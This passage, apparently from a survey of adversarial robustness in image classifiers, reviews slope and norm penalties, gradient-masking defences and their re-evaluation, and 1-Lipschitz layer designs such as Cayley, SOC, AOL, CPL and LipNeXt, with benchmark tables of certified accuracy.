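where y is the network's output, x is the image and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it is never smaller than the spectral norm. Computing this penalty for the whole network was too expensive, so they added up the same quantity layer by layer, using each layer's output and its own input. They called the result a deep contractive network.

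The attack, a version of Szegedy and colleagues' optimisation method, still fooled the contractive networks on every image. It needed between 8% and 27% more distortion to do so, depending on the architecture, and clean error rose by up to half a percentage point. Training with random noise worked almost as well. The attack needed an average distortion of 0.099 to fool one ordinary network trained with noise added to every layer, compared with 0.102 for its contractive version, and both networks had a clean error of 2.0%.

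Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, point out that the layer-by-layer penalty is weight decay if one ignores the activations. The slope of a linear layer is its weight matrix, so penalising the slope penalises the weights. ReLU changes this only by leaving out units that are inactive on a given image. Gu and Rigazio's ordinary networks already had weight decay in their fully connected layers, which may explain the modest gain. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) adds that the evidence for contractive networks comes from this one type of attack, and many stronger attacks have appeared since.

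A cheaper penalty uses the gradient of the loss, which is a single list of numbers rather than a matrix. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on

H + λ · ‖∇ₓH‖₂²

where H is the log-loss. The penalty is small when no slight change to the pixels would alter the loss much. Drucker and Le Cun had introduced it in 1992 under the name "double backpropagation". On MNIST, SVHN and a set of letter images, the penalised networks withstood one-step perturbations computed on other networks, and generally did better than adversarially trained networks when the perturbations were large. Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that they seemed vulnerable to direct attacks.

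The loss gradient is also an imperfect measure of sensitivity. For the log-loss,

∇ₓH = Jᵀ(p − t)

where p lists the probabilities the network gives to the classes, and t has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient is small if J is small, but also if the network is very confident, because p − t is then close to zero. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 2 on a correctly classified image, and its designer multiplies all scores by ten. No decision boundary moves. The probability of the wrong class falls from 12% to two in a billion, and the loss gradient shrinks by a factor of nearly six million, although J has grown tenfold.

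Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, had this effect. It trains a network on the probabilities produced by a first network, and divides the scores by a constant during training but not in use. Ross and Doshi-Velez used a constant of 50. On MNIST and the letter images, the distilled networks' gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and the one-step attack usually left the images unchanged. Perturbations made using other networks fooled the distilled networks at least as easily as they fooled undefended ones. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) still presents distillation as cutting an attack's success from 95% to under 0.5%, and attributes this to gradients that shrink by a factor of 10³⁰, which is gradient masking.

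In the gradient-penalised networks, by contrast, the probabilities for the losing classes stayed above zero, and perturbations computed on these networks fooled every other network in the test. This suggests that their gradients remained informative, so masking probably does not explain their resistance to transferred attacks.

Jakubovitz and Giryes, in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the Jacobian of the scores themselves, so confidence alone cannot reduce the penalty. They add λ‖J‖_F to the loss, computed over the training images, in a second phase after ordinary training. To a first approximation, they show, the smallest perturbation that changes the label has a 2-norm of at least

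margin / (√2 · ‖J(x)‖_F)

This is the formula for the certified radius, but it uses the slope at one image instead of the network's Lipschitz constant, so it gives only an estimate.

They tested the method with DeepFool. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent and the average size of the perturbation DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the image's 2-norm.

| Training method | MNIST clean | MNIST perturbation | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 perturbation |
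|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08 | 20.67 | 88.79 | 1.21 |
| Adversarial training | 99.03 | 22.38 | 88.88 | 1.23 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25 | 23.43 | 88.56 | 1.43 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64 | 29.03 | 88.91 | 2.08 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44 | 34.24 | 89.16 | 3.42 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00 | 36.29 | 88.49 | 6.03 |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly triples the size of the perturbation DeepFool needs, without reducing clean accuracy. Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz penalty applies to the differences between the rows of the Jacobian J. Only these differences affect the label, because raising every score equally leaves the label unchanged. This penalty's weaker result is therefore surprising, and may reflect the strength chosen for each penalty.

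DeepFool can overestimate the distance to the nearest boundary, because it follows a series of linear approximations and may miss a closer one. The adversarial training in the table follows Goodfellow and colleagues' early method and barely helped on CIFAR-10, so the comparison is weak evidence about the multi-step version. Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested their method against the one-step sign attack, where it did best, and against an attack that changes a few pixels. Against the few-pixel attack, it did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the input-gradient penalty on MNIST. They did not test projected gradient descent.

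### Why a low slope at an image gives no guarantee nearby

The function x − sin(2πx)/(2π) has slope 1 − cos(2πx), which is zero at every whole number. A penalty on the slope, measured only at whole numbers, would therefore be zero. Yet the function rises by 1 from each whole number to the next, and its slope halfway between them is 2. A classifier's scores must likewise change somewhere between an image of a cat and an image of a dog. Penalising the slope at the two images moves the change away from them, but does not determine how far.

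The change in the scores is the accumulated effect of the slope along the way:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ · (largest spectral norm of J between x and x + δ)

A certificate requires a bound on this largest value for every direction the attacker might choose, but the penalty involves only the value at x. In a ReLU network, J is constant while the same units are active, so the estimate from J(x) is exact within that region. J can change abruptly once a perturbation switches a unit on or off. The penalty also doesn't bound the slope at test images, because they aren't used in training.

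Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the Jacobian's Frobenius norm at the original MNIST images and at the versions DeepFool had perturbed. Their Jacobian penalty gave the lowest average norm at both points, but the average rose by 75% between them, from 0.0315 to 0.055. It rose from 0.14 to 0.188 without a defence, and hardly changed with adversarial training, from 0.141 to 0.143. Part of the 75% rise may be because DeepFool had to move further from the original image to fool the penalised network.

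### Penalties on the norms of the layers

A penalty on the weights avoids the dependence on particular images. Yoshida and Miyato train on

loss + (λ/2) · Σ σ(W)²

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix W and the sum runs over all layers. They estimate σ(W) by power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by W, then by Wᵀ, and repeats. Each round multiplies the vector's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the largest soon dominates. Because the weights change little from one training step to the next, the method can reuse the vector and needs only one round per step.

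Weight decay shrinks all the singular values by penalising their squares. Yoshida and Miyato's spectral penalty acts only on the largest, whereas Parseval training also raises the small ones. They aimed to improve accuracy on new images, not to defend against attacks. With batches of 4,096 images, their penalty gave the highest test accuracy in all four settings. On CIFAR-10 it reached 88.5%, compared with 86.3% for weight decay. With batches of 64, weight decay was slightly better for both CIFAR-100 networks.

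The spectral norm penalty has done poorly as a defence. In the SVHN test by Tsuzuku and colleagues, a network trained with it was about as accurate under attack as one trained with weight decay. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, tested Yoshida and Miyato's version on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network and a wide residual network. They set its strength so that clean accuracy matched that of adversarial training. The singular values of the Jacobian at test images were almost the same as after ordinary training, and robustness improved little. Ten rounds of power iteration per step gave the same result as one.

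Roth and colleagues argue that a penalty on the global Lipschitz constant would mainly smooth regions without any images. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant around the images of each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes, and those sharp changes would make its Lipschitz constant large. Roth and colleagues also used batch normalisation in their networks, which may have cancelled part of the penalty.

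Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, apply the same penalty to every layer except the last. They had in mind networks that first learn general features and later receive a new last layer for each task. If Φ(x) is the list of features before the last layer, they prove that the smallest perturbation that changes the label from class c to class k, if it lies within a distance R of x, has a 2-norm of at least

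cos θ · ‖Φ(x)‖₂ / (largest spectral norm of Φ's Jacobian within R of x)

where θ is the angle between Φ(x) and the difference between the last layer's weights for c and those for k. Finding the largest slope in the whole neighbourhood would be slow, so they replace it with the slope at x and then bound that by the product of the layers' norms, which leads back to the sum of squares. In doing so they also drop ‖Φ(x)‖₂ from the formula. Halving all the features halves both ‖Φ(x)‖₂ and the slope, so the bound does not change, and a new last layer can double its weights to compensate. A smaller penalty therefore need not mean a more robust network.

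Yang and colleagues measured robustness with an attack that uses only the predicted labels and searches for the closest point with a different label. On MNIST, leaving the last layer out of the penalty gave larger distances and reduced accuracy less than penalising all layers. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer residual network, the two versions performed similarly, and both improved clean accuracy and robustness. Most of the gain came from images that had been very close to a boundary. The benefit was clearest when they trained a network with the penalty on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then adapted it to CIFAR-10 without the penalty. Clean accuracy stayed at 96%, and the average distance rose substantially. Using the penalty during the adaptation usually reduced robustness. The measured distances are upper limits, because an attacker with access to the gradients might find closer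 adversarial examples.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the slope

Roth and colleagues combined a spectral penalty with the training images by using the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each image:

loss + (λ/2) · σ(J(x))²

Roth and colleagues penalise σ(J(x)), the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian J at input x. They compute it by power iteration, in which a forward pass multiplies the current direction by J and a backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ. Projected gradient descent uses the same two passes to compute a perturbation, and Roth and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adversarial training is equivalent to a penalty of this kind.

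The main idea fits in one line. Suppose the attacker tries to move the scores as far as possible, and the budget ε is so small that the same ReLU units stay active. The network is then linear within the budget, and

max ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ = max ‖Jδ‖ = ε · ‖J‖

where both maxima are over perturbations no larger than ε. Training against the worst perturbation therefore penalises the norm of J, multiplied by ε. The theorem covers the 1-norm, the 2-norm and the maximum norm, and allows different norms for the perturbation and the scores. With the 2-norm for both, ‖J‖ is the spectral norm.

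The exact result requires that all perturbations within the budget lie in one linear region, that the attack maximise the distance between clean and perturbed scores rather than the usual log-loss, and that its step size tend to infinity, so that each step depends only on the latest gradient. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence holds approximately as long as J changes little within the budget. In their experiments, adversarially trained networks stayed nearly linear for perturbations up to about the size used in training.

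On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and the new penalty gave equally robust networks under a ten-step attack, and Roth and colleagues report that longer attacks did not alter their conclusions. Both methods reduced the large singular values of the Jacobian near the images and enlarged the linear regions around test images, but had no effect on the linear regions around random points in the input space. Like other local penalties, adversarial training therefore flattens the network near the data but guarantees nothing elsewhere. It takes about as much computation as the new penalty, since both need several passes through the network for every batch.

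The theory also explains why weaker penalties fail against iterated attacks. An ordinary gradient corresponds to one round of power iteration, and the direction it gives may be far from the most harmful one. Suppose J has one singular value of 3 and a hundred of 2, and the search starts with equal components in all these directions. After one round, the search direction is stretched by a factor of 2.06. After ten, the factor is almost exactly 3. A defence trained against the result of one round can leave the worst direction largely untouched, and an iterated attack will find it. Similarly, Roth and colleagues expect the Frobenius norm, which Jakubovitz and Giryes use, to work less well than the spectral norm because it spreads the penalty over all the singular values.

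### Activations that hide the gradient

Bounded activations such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), level off when their input z is large. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks to operate in these flat, or saturated, regions. At z = 20, the sigmoid's slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The product of six such slopes, about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. In a comment on the paper the same year, Brendel and Bethge showed that attacks on saturated networks failed because of such numerical limits, and that they succeeded after a simple step to stabilise the gradient.

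Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, hid the gradient on purpose. They argued that adversarial examples may be impossible to eliminate, so a designer should make them hard to find. Their activation function looks at all N outputs of a layer together:

φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest outputs, and 0 otherwise

"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" uses an activation function that keeps the k largest of a layer's N outputs and sets the rest to zero, with k fixed at a fraction of N, usually 10% or 20%. If k is 1 and two outputs are 3.00 and 2.99, the function returns 3.00 and 0. Raising the second output by 0.02 changes the result to 0 and 3.01, a jump of about 4.2. The jump stays about as large however close the two outputs are, so the function, unlike a Parseval layer, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

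Xiao and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently wide layer, even a small change to the input is very likely to change which units win. An attacker's gradient is then accurate only in a tiny region around the image. They argue that the network remains trainable because a change to the weights alters the winners much less often than a change to the image does, and because averaging over many training images smooths the loss.

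They tested 18-layer residual networks against perturbations with a maximum norm of about 8 grey levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 12 for SVHN. The table gives accuracies in per cent with k set to 10% of each layer. "Attacked" is the paper's worst-case accuracy across several attacks, including projected gradient descent, DeepFool and perturbations generated on another network.

| Dataset | Training | ReLU clean | ReLU attacked | k-winners clean | k-winners attacked |
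|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 92.9 | 0.0 | 89.3 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 83.5 | 43.6 | 78.9 | 50.7 |
| SVHN | ordinary | 95.1 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 10.2 |
| SVHN | adversarial | 84.2 | 42.7 | 79.9 | 56.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinarily trained k-winners network's accuracy was 55.6% under DeepFool, 27.9% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 13.1% under a gradient attack with momentum. The ReLU network's accuracy was 1.5% or lower under all three. The wide spread in the k-winners results suggests that some attacks missed adversarial examples that others could find. Xiao and colleagues took some reassurance from finding that perturbations transferred from other networks did less damage than direct attacks, but Popovic and colleagues found that passing such checks does not rule out gradient masking.

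*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined the defence because success through deliberate masking would contradict the prevailing view that masking is a fundamental flaw. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that a direct attack with 400 iterations and an averaged gradient estimate had already shown the defence to be vulnerable. Averaging works because the loss at many points around the image reveals the overall trend, even if the function jumps between them. Xiao and colleagues had argued that attackers could not replace the activation with a smooth approximation, since the errors would build up from layer to layer. Averaging the whole network's output avoids this problem because it does not approximate individual layers.

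### Smooth activations and multi-resolution ensembles

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero, so the gradient can change abruptly between nearby images. Smooth activations avoid this jump. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie and colleagues replaced ReLU with smooth functions of similar shape. They argued that this gives adversarial training better gradients, both for finding harder examples and for updating the weights. For a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 33.0% to 42.3%, and clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points. Smooth activations also give an attacker more useful gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the improvement. They are not a defence without adversarial training.

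Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, changed the network's structure instead. Their classifier receives several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, makes predictions from intermediate layers as well as the last one, and combines these predictions with a rule that limits the influence of any single one. This is meant to force an attacker to fool many partly independent predictors at once. They reported high robustness even without adversarial training. Perturbations computed against the network also looked to people like the target class, which seemed to support the result.

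Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-evaluated the defence later that year in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They found that both the randomness and the rule for combining predictions severely masked the gradients. Using standard adaptive techniques and a maximum-norm limit of 8 grey levels, they reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

In the table, "after training" means someone can compute a bound from the finished weights, but the bound may be too loose to certify a useful radius.

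| Method | What changes | Certificate | Results under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep contractive network | Penalty on each layer's slope at training images | No | Attack still always succeeds, with 8–27% more distortion |
| Input-gradient penalty | Penalty on the loss gradient at training images | No | Resists transferred one-step attacks but seems vulnerable to direct ones |
| Jacobian penalty | Penalty on the slope of the scores at training images | No | Large gains under DeepFool and the one-step attack in its developers' tests |
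| Spectral norm penalty | Penalty on every layer's norm | After training | Little or no gain on CIFAR-10 and SVHN |
| Representation-layer penalty | Penalty on every layer's norm except the last | After training | Gains against a label-only attack in its developers' tests |
| Data-dependent spectral penalty | Penalty on the largest local stretch at training images | No | Matches adversarial training under iterated attacks in its developers' tests |
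| Saturated units | Activations operate where they are flat | No | Fails once the attacker stabilises the gradient |
| k-winners-take-all | Only the largest outputs of a layer pass | No | Vulnerable to attacks that average the gradient |
| Smooth activations | Smooth function replaces ReLU in adversarial training | No | Higher robust accuracy on ImageNet, without hiding gradients |
| Multi-resolution self-ensemble | Noisy copies and predictions from several layers | No | Falls from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attack |

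## How do later networks enforce the sensitivity limit exactly?

Parseval training only pulls singular values towards 1, so a layer can still exceed the limit. Later designs rule this out by changing what the optimiser adjusts. It works on a matrix of free parameters θ, and a fixed formula Φ turns θ into the layer's weights:

W = Φ(θ), with ‖Φ(θ)‖₂ ≤ 1 for every θ

The layer therefore cannot stretch distances, however large the training step in θ. Brau and colleagues call this approach parameterisation. The formula runs at every training step and gradients have to pass back through it, which slows training. After training, one can usually compute the weights once and store them.

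Later networks also have to close two other gaps in the Parseval design. They apply the same limit to the last layer as to the others, and they don't use batch normalisation. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz before, during and after training.

### Division by the largest singular value

The simplest formula divides the matrix by its own spectral norm:

Φ(θ) = θ / ‖θ‖₂

Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image generators, divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value. This scales every singular value by the same factor, so only the largest is sure to become 1. For example, θ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], written row by row, has singular values 1.62 and 0.62, which become 1 and 0.38. If ten such layers all shrink the same direction, less than a ten-thousandth of it survives. A difference between two classes in that direction almost disappears, and so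 does the margin.

The limit also depends on computing the norm correctly. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives too small a divisor and leaves the layer's true Lipschitz constant above 1. Brau and colleagues suggest Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that rounding can also produce false certificates.

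### Formulas for orthogonal matrices

Every singular value of an orthogonal matrix is 1, so the matrix doesn't shrink any vector. Two of the formulas start from a skew-symmetric matrix, which changes sign when transposed. Any square matrix θ can be used to make a skew-symmetric matrix A = θ − θᵀ.

The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter brought to this problem in 2021, is

Φ(θ) = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

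The inverse always exists, because the eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix are imaginary or zero and so can never cancel the 1s of I. Transposing swaps I + A with I − A, and the two commute, so the product of ΦᵀΦ collapses to the identity. For A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] the calculation is short:

I − A = [[1, −1], [1, 1]]

(I + A)⁻¹ = ½ [[1, −1], [1, 1]]

Φ = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]

This matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn. If the off-diagonal entries of the skew-symmetric matrix are a and −a instead of 1 and −1, the angle is 2·arctan(a), so a half turn would need an infinite a. Luo and colleagues state that, in general, the transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, which rules out half turns and mirror images.

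The matrix exponential uses the same A:

Φ(θ) = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

For a skew-symmetric matrix A, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. In the 2×2 case, where the off-diagonal entries of A are ±a, exp(A) rotates the plane by a radians, and a half turn needs only a = π. In 2021, Singla and Feizi built skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) on the power series for exp(A). SOC scales A to a norm of at most 1, then truncates the series at five terms in training and twelve in use, which leaves an omitted part below 1% and a few billionths respectively.

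LOT, a method of 2022, sets Φ(θ) = θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2). If θ = UΣVᵀ, the result is UVᵀ, which keeps the directions of θ and resets every singular value to 1. The block reflector (BRO) of Lai and colleagues (2025) works with a tall θ that has fewer columns than rows:

Φ(θ) = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ

The product θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ projects a vector onto the span of θ's columns. Subtracting this projection once removes the vector's component in that span, and subtracting it twice reverses that component. With θ = (1, 0)ᵀ, the resulting matrix is [[−1, 0], [0, 1]], a reflection that the Cayley transform cannot produce. θ has fewer columns than rows because a square, invertible θ would always give −I and leave nothing to learn.

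### Layers that bound the norm without exact orthogonality

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, avoid both inverses and iterations. Their AOL layer rescales the columns of θ:

Φ(θ) = θD, where D is diagonal and Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2)

Each entry of θᵀθ is the dot product of two columns of θ, so a column that overlaps with many others gets a larger divisor. These divisors are large enough to guarantee that ‖θDu‖ ≤ ‖u‖ for every u. Each diagonal entry of D⁻² − θᵀθ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and a symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues. Hence ‖θv‖ ≤ ‖D⁻¹v‖ for every v, and setting v = Du gives the bound.

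For θ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the divisors are √2 and √3, and the rescaled matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.41, which is only slightly better than plain division. But if the columns are perpendicular, the divisors are their lengths and the rescaled matrix is exactly orthogonal. Prach and Lampert find that training makes the columns nearly perpendicular.

The convex potential layer (CPL) comes from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021). It is a residual layer with the activation σ, usually ReLU, built in:

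x − (2 / ‖W‖₂²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b)

The slope of a CPL layer at any point is I − 2WᵀSW/‖W‖₂², where S is a diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes, each between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of WᵀSW lie between 0 and ‖W‖₂², so the eigenvalues of the layer's slope lie between −1 and 1, and the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs. Because CPL subtracts a term of controlled size instead of adding one, it can keep the direct path from input to output at full strength, which the averaging in Parseval networks does not.

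CPL still needs the spectral norm of W. The SLL layer replaces that norm with AOL's rescaling, computed for Wᵀ:

x − 2WᵀD²σ(Wx + b)

The original version, in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), has an additional learnable diagonal matrix, which is redundant because W and b can already express its effect. That paper also derives spectral normalisation, orthogonal layers, AOL and CPL from a common framework.

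### Why convolutions are harder

These formulas suit layers whose weight matrices are small enough to handle whole. A convolution is also multiplication by a matrix, but for a 32×32 image with 64 channels that matrix is 65,536 × 65,536, with four billion entries determined by only 36,864 kernel weights. Applying the Cayley transform to the full matrix is impractical. Orthogonalising the small reshaped kernel, as Parseval networks do, controls the norm of the kernel matrix rather than the norm of the convolution.

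Kernel methods compute a new k×k kernel whose convolution is guaranteed to obey the limit. AOL does this by convolving the original kernel with itself to get the dot products it needs. BCOP (2019) builds the new kernel from 2k − 1 matrices that it orthogonalises with Björck's procedure. In both methods, the amount of computation needed to produce the kernel does not depend on image size, and after training the layer is an ordinary convolution.

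Frequency-domain methods use the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. If the image wraps round at its edges, a convolution with c channels acts on each frequency separately, through its own c×c matrix. The Fourier transform preserves lengths (up to a fixed scale), so the convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each matrix is. Cayley and LOT layers apply their formulas to each matrix. A 32×32 image needs about 512 matrices, after allowing for symmetry, compared with nine in a 3×3 kernel. Converting the result back would give a kernel as large as the image, so the layer stays in the frequency domain and has to transform every image there and back, even after training.

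*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much computation these layers need. The leading term for preparing an AOL layer's weights is c³k⁴, or 81c³ for a 3×3 kernel. For Cayley it is s²c³, where s is the side of the image, which makes 1,024c³ at 32 pixels and 65,536c³ at 256. LOT needs about 40 times as much computation as Cayley because it repeats its matrix products over ten iterations. SOC needs little computation to prepare its weights, but it applies the convolution again for each term of the series on every image, and the result cannot be stored in advance.

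### Memory, speed and certified accuracy

Published results for these layers are hard to compare because the architectures and training times differ. Prach and colleagues tested seven of them with the same convolutional network, loss and optimiser, and a fixed training time on one graphics processor. They left out Parseval networks, which offer no guarantee. They tested each layer in four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and used 16 trial runs to choose learning rates. They used the MaxMin activation, which sorts pairs of numbers, because ReLU restricts what a 1-Lipschitz network can express.

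The table gives CRA in per cent at ε = 36/255 in the 2-norm after 24 hours of training, for the best size of each layer. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and 64-pixel images. Imagenette has ten easily distinguished classes and, here, 256-pixel images. The second column shows how many passes a network of 25 million parameters (fewer for BCOP) makes through the CIFAR training set in two hours.

| Layer | Passes in 2 hours | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
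|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 201 | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | 522 | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 11 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | no result |
| SLL | 353 | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 367 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 94 | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 70 | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

CPL trains only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution, while SOC takes about three times as long. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. Once trained, most layers need about as much memory as an ordinary convolution, but Cayley and LOT need more because they store a matrix for every frequency. AOL and BCOP run at normal speed once trained. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, SOC where computation is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP where predictions must be fast. However, CPL is sensitive to its starting weights. One of its CIFAR-100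 networks broke down numerically and finished at 1% accuracy, which is chance level.

The range on CIFAR-10 is only about five points, and with one figure per setting, the smaller gaps may be noise. Two of the researchers also worked on AOL, which finished in the lower half on CIFAR-10, so the comparison doesn't look biased. However, they chose all learning rates from two-hour runs, which may have disadvantaged slow methods such as LOT.

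The *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024) suggests that a layer performs well if it can easily pass its input on unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC can do this easily, and AOL and LOT at least start out doing it, but neither is true of BCOP and Cayley. The proposed explanation is that alternating MaxMin with layers far from the identity makes the activations for different images more alike from layer to layer, which lowers the margins. The results fit this only partly, since LOT beats SLL on all three datasets where both have results.

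The appendix also describes a check on the code. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the spread of a batch of images cannot grow from one layer to the next. It did grow in the published implementation of an eighth method, explicitly constructed orthogonal convolutions, and power iteration confirmed that individual layers exceeded the limit. That implementation therefore lacks the guarantee that the method's formula provides on paper.

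### LipNeXt: training on the orthogonal matrices themselves

All these layers recompute their formula at every training step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start from a weight matrix X that is already orthogonal and change it only by rotation. In its basic form, the update is

X ← X · exp(−ηA), with A = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX)

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to X and η is the learning rate. A is skew-symmetric, so the exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal too. Ordinary gradient descent adds −ηG to X and so leaves the set of orthogonal matrices at the first step.

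Computing a matrix exponential in full is slow, but large networks train with small learning rates, so each rotation is tiny and a few terms of the series are enough. When the exponent B has a Frobenius norm below 0.05, LipNeXt uses only I + B + B²/2, which stretches lengths by less than one part in a million. To stop errors from building up, the method decomposes X into UΣVᵀ at the end of each pass through the data and replaces it with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. It also returns at regular intervals to an earlier X and applies half of the rotation accumulated since. Leaving out either safeguard lowers CRA on CIFAR-10 by less than a point at ε = 36/255. The extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update.

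Brau and colleagues know of no update of this kind for convolution kernels. LipNeXt manages without them by moving parts of the image. Each block takes these steps:

1. Add a learned pattern that marks positions, then multiply the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R.
2. Shift a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down. Whatever leaves at one edge comes back at the opposite edge.
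3. Multiply by Rᵀ and by a second orthogonal matrix M, and add an offset.
4. Replace three quarters of the channels by their absolute values.

A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves every distance, and taking absolute values never increases a distance. Each block spreads information one pixel further. Without shifts, CRA on CIFAR-10 drops from 73.2% to 53.6%. If every channel shifts, it drops to 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where a feature was.

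Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem. A single-channel convolution with a stride of one pixel and wrap-round edges preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts its input and, if the weight is −1, also flips the sign.

A convolution that preserves all distances can have only one non-zero weight in its kernel, and that weight must be 1 or −1 to preserve lengths. Two images with one bright pixel each, in different places, are perpendicular as lists of numbers, and the convolution must keep them perpendicular. Its outputs for these images are two shifted copies of the kernel. If the kernel has several non-zero weights, the first being a and the last b in reading order, the bright pixels can be placed so that a in one copy lands on b in the other. No other non-zero weights overlap, so the dot product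 of the outputs is ab, which is not zero, and the outputs are not perpendicular.

The argument requires an image large enough that the copies do not overlap again by wrapping around the edge. A side of 2k − 1 pixels is enough, but the published theorem omits this size condition. On a circular row of three pixels, for example, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) preserves all distances although it is not a shift. This exception does not affect LipNeXt, because shifts preserve distances at any image size. The theorem also does not rule out convolutions that mix channels, which can be orthogonal without being shifts. Steps 1 to 3 of a LipNeXt block amount to such a convolution.

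LipNeXt's simpler operations allow training in a 16-bit number format. The previous leading designs could not fully use this format. LiResNet, which estimates its layers' norms by power iteration and penalises them, sometimes overflowed, and BRONet, which is built from block reflectors, needs complex numbers for its Fourier transforms. A LipNeXt network with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight processors, while BRONet, with 86 million, takes 10.5. Brau and colleagues caution that whether LipNeXt's limit holds now depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

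### The record on small images

The usual budget of 36/255, about 0.14, is small. It allows a change of 36 grey levels in one colour value of one pixel, or about 0.65 of a level in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. The table, from Hu and colleagues, gives percentages for networks trained without extra data. The years refer to conference publication.

| Network | Year | Parameters | CIFAR-10 clean | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 108/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | CRA at 36/255 |
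|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21M | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 | 43.3 | 29.2 |
| SOC | 2021 | 27M | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 | 47.8 | 34.8 |
| LOT | 2022 | 18M | 77.1 | 64.3 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 35.2 |
| CPL | 2022 | 236M | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 | 47.8 | 33.4 |
| AOL | 2022 | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 43.7 | 33.7 |
| SLL | 2023 | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 | 47.8 | 36.7 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 53.0 | 40.2 |
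| BRONet | 2025 | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | 54.3 | 40.2 |
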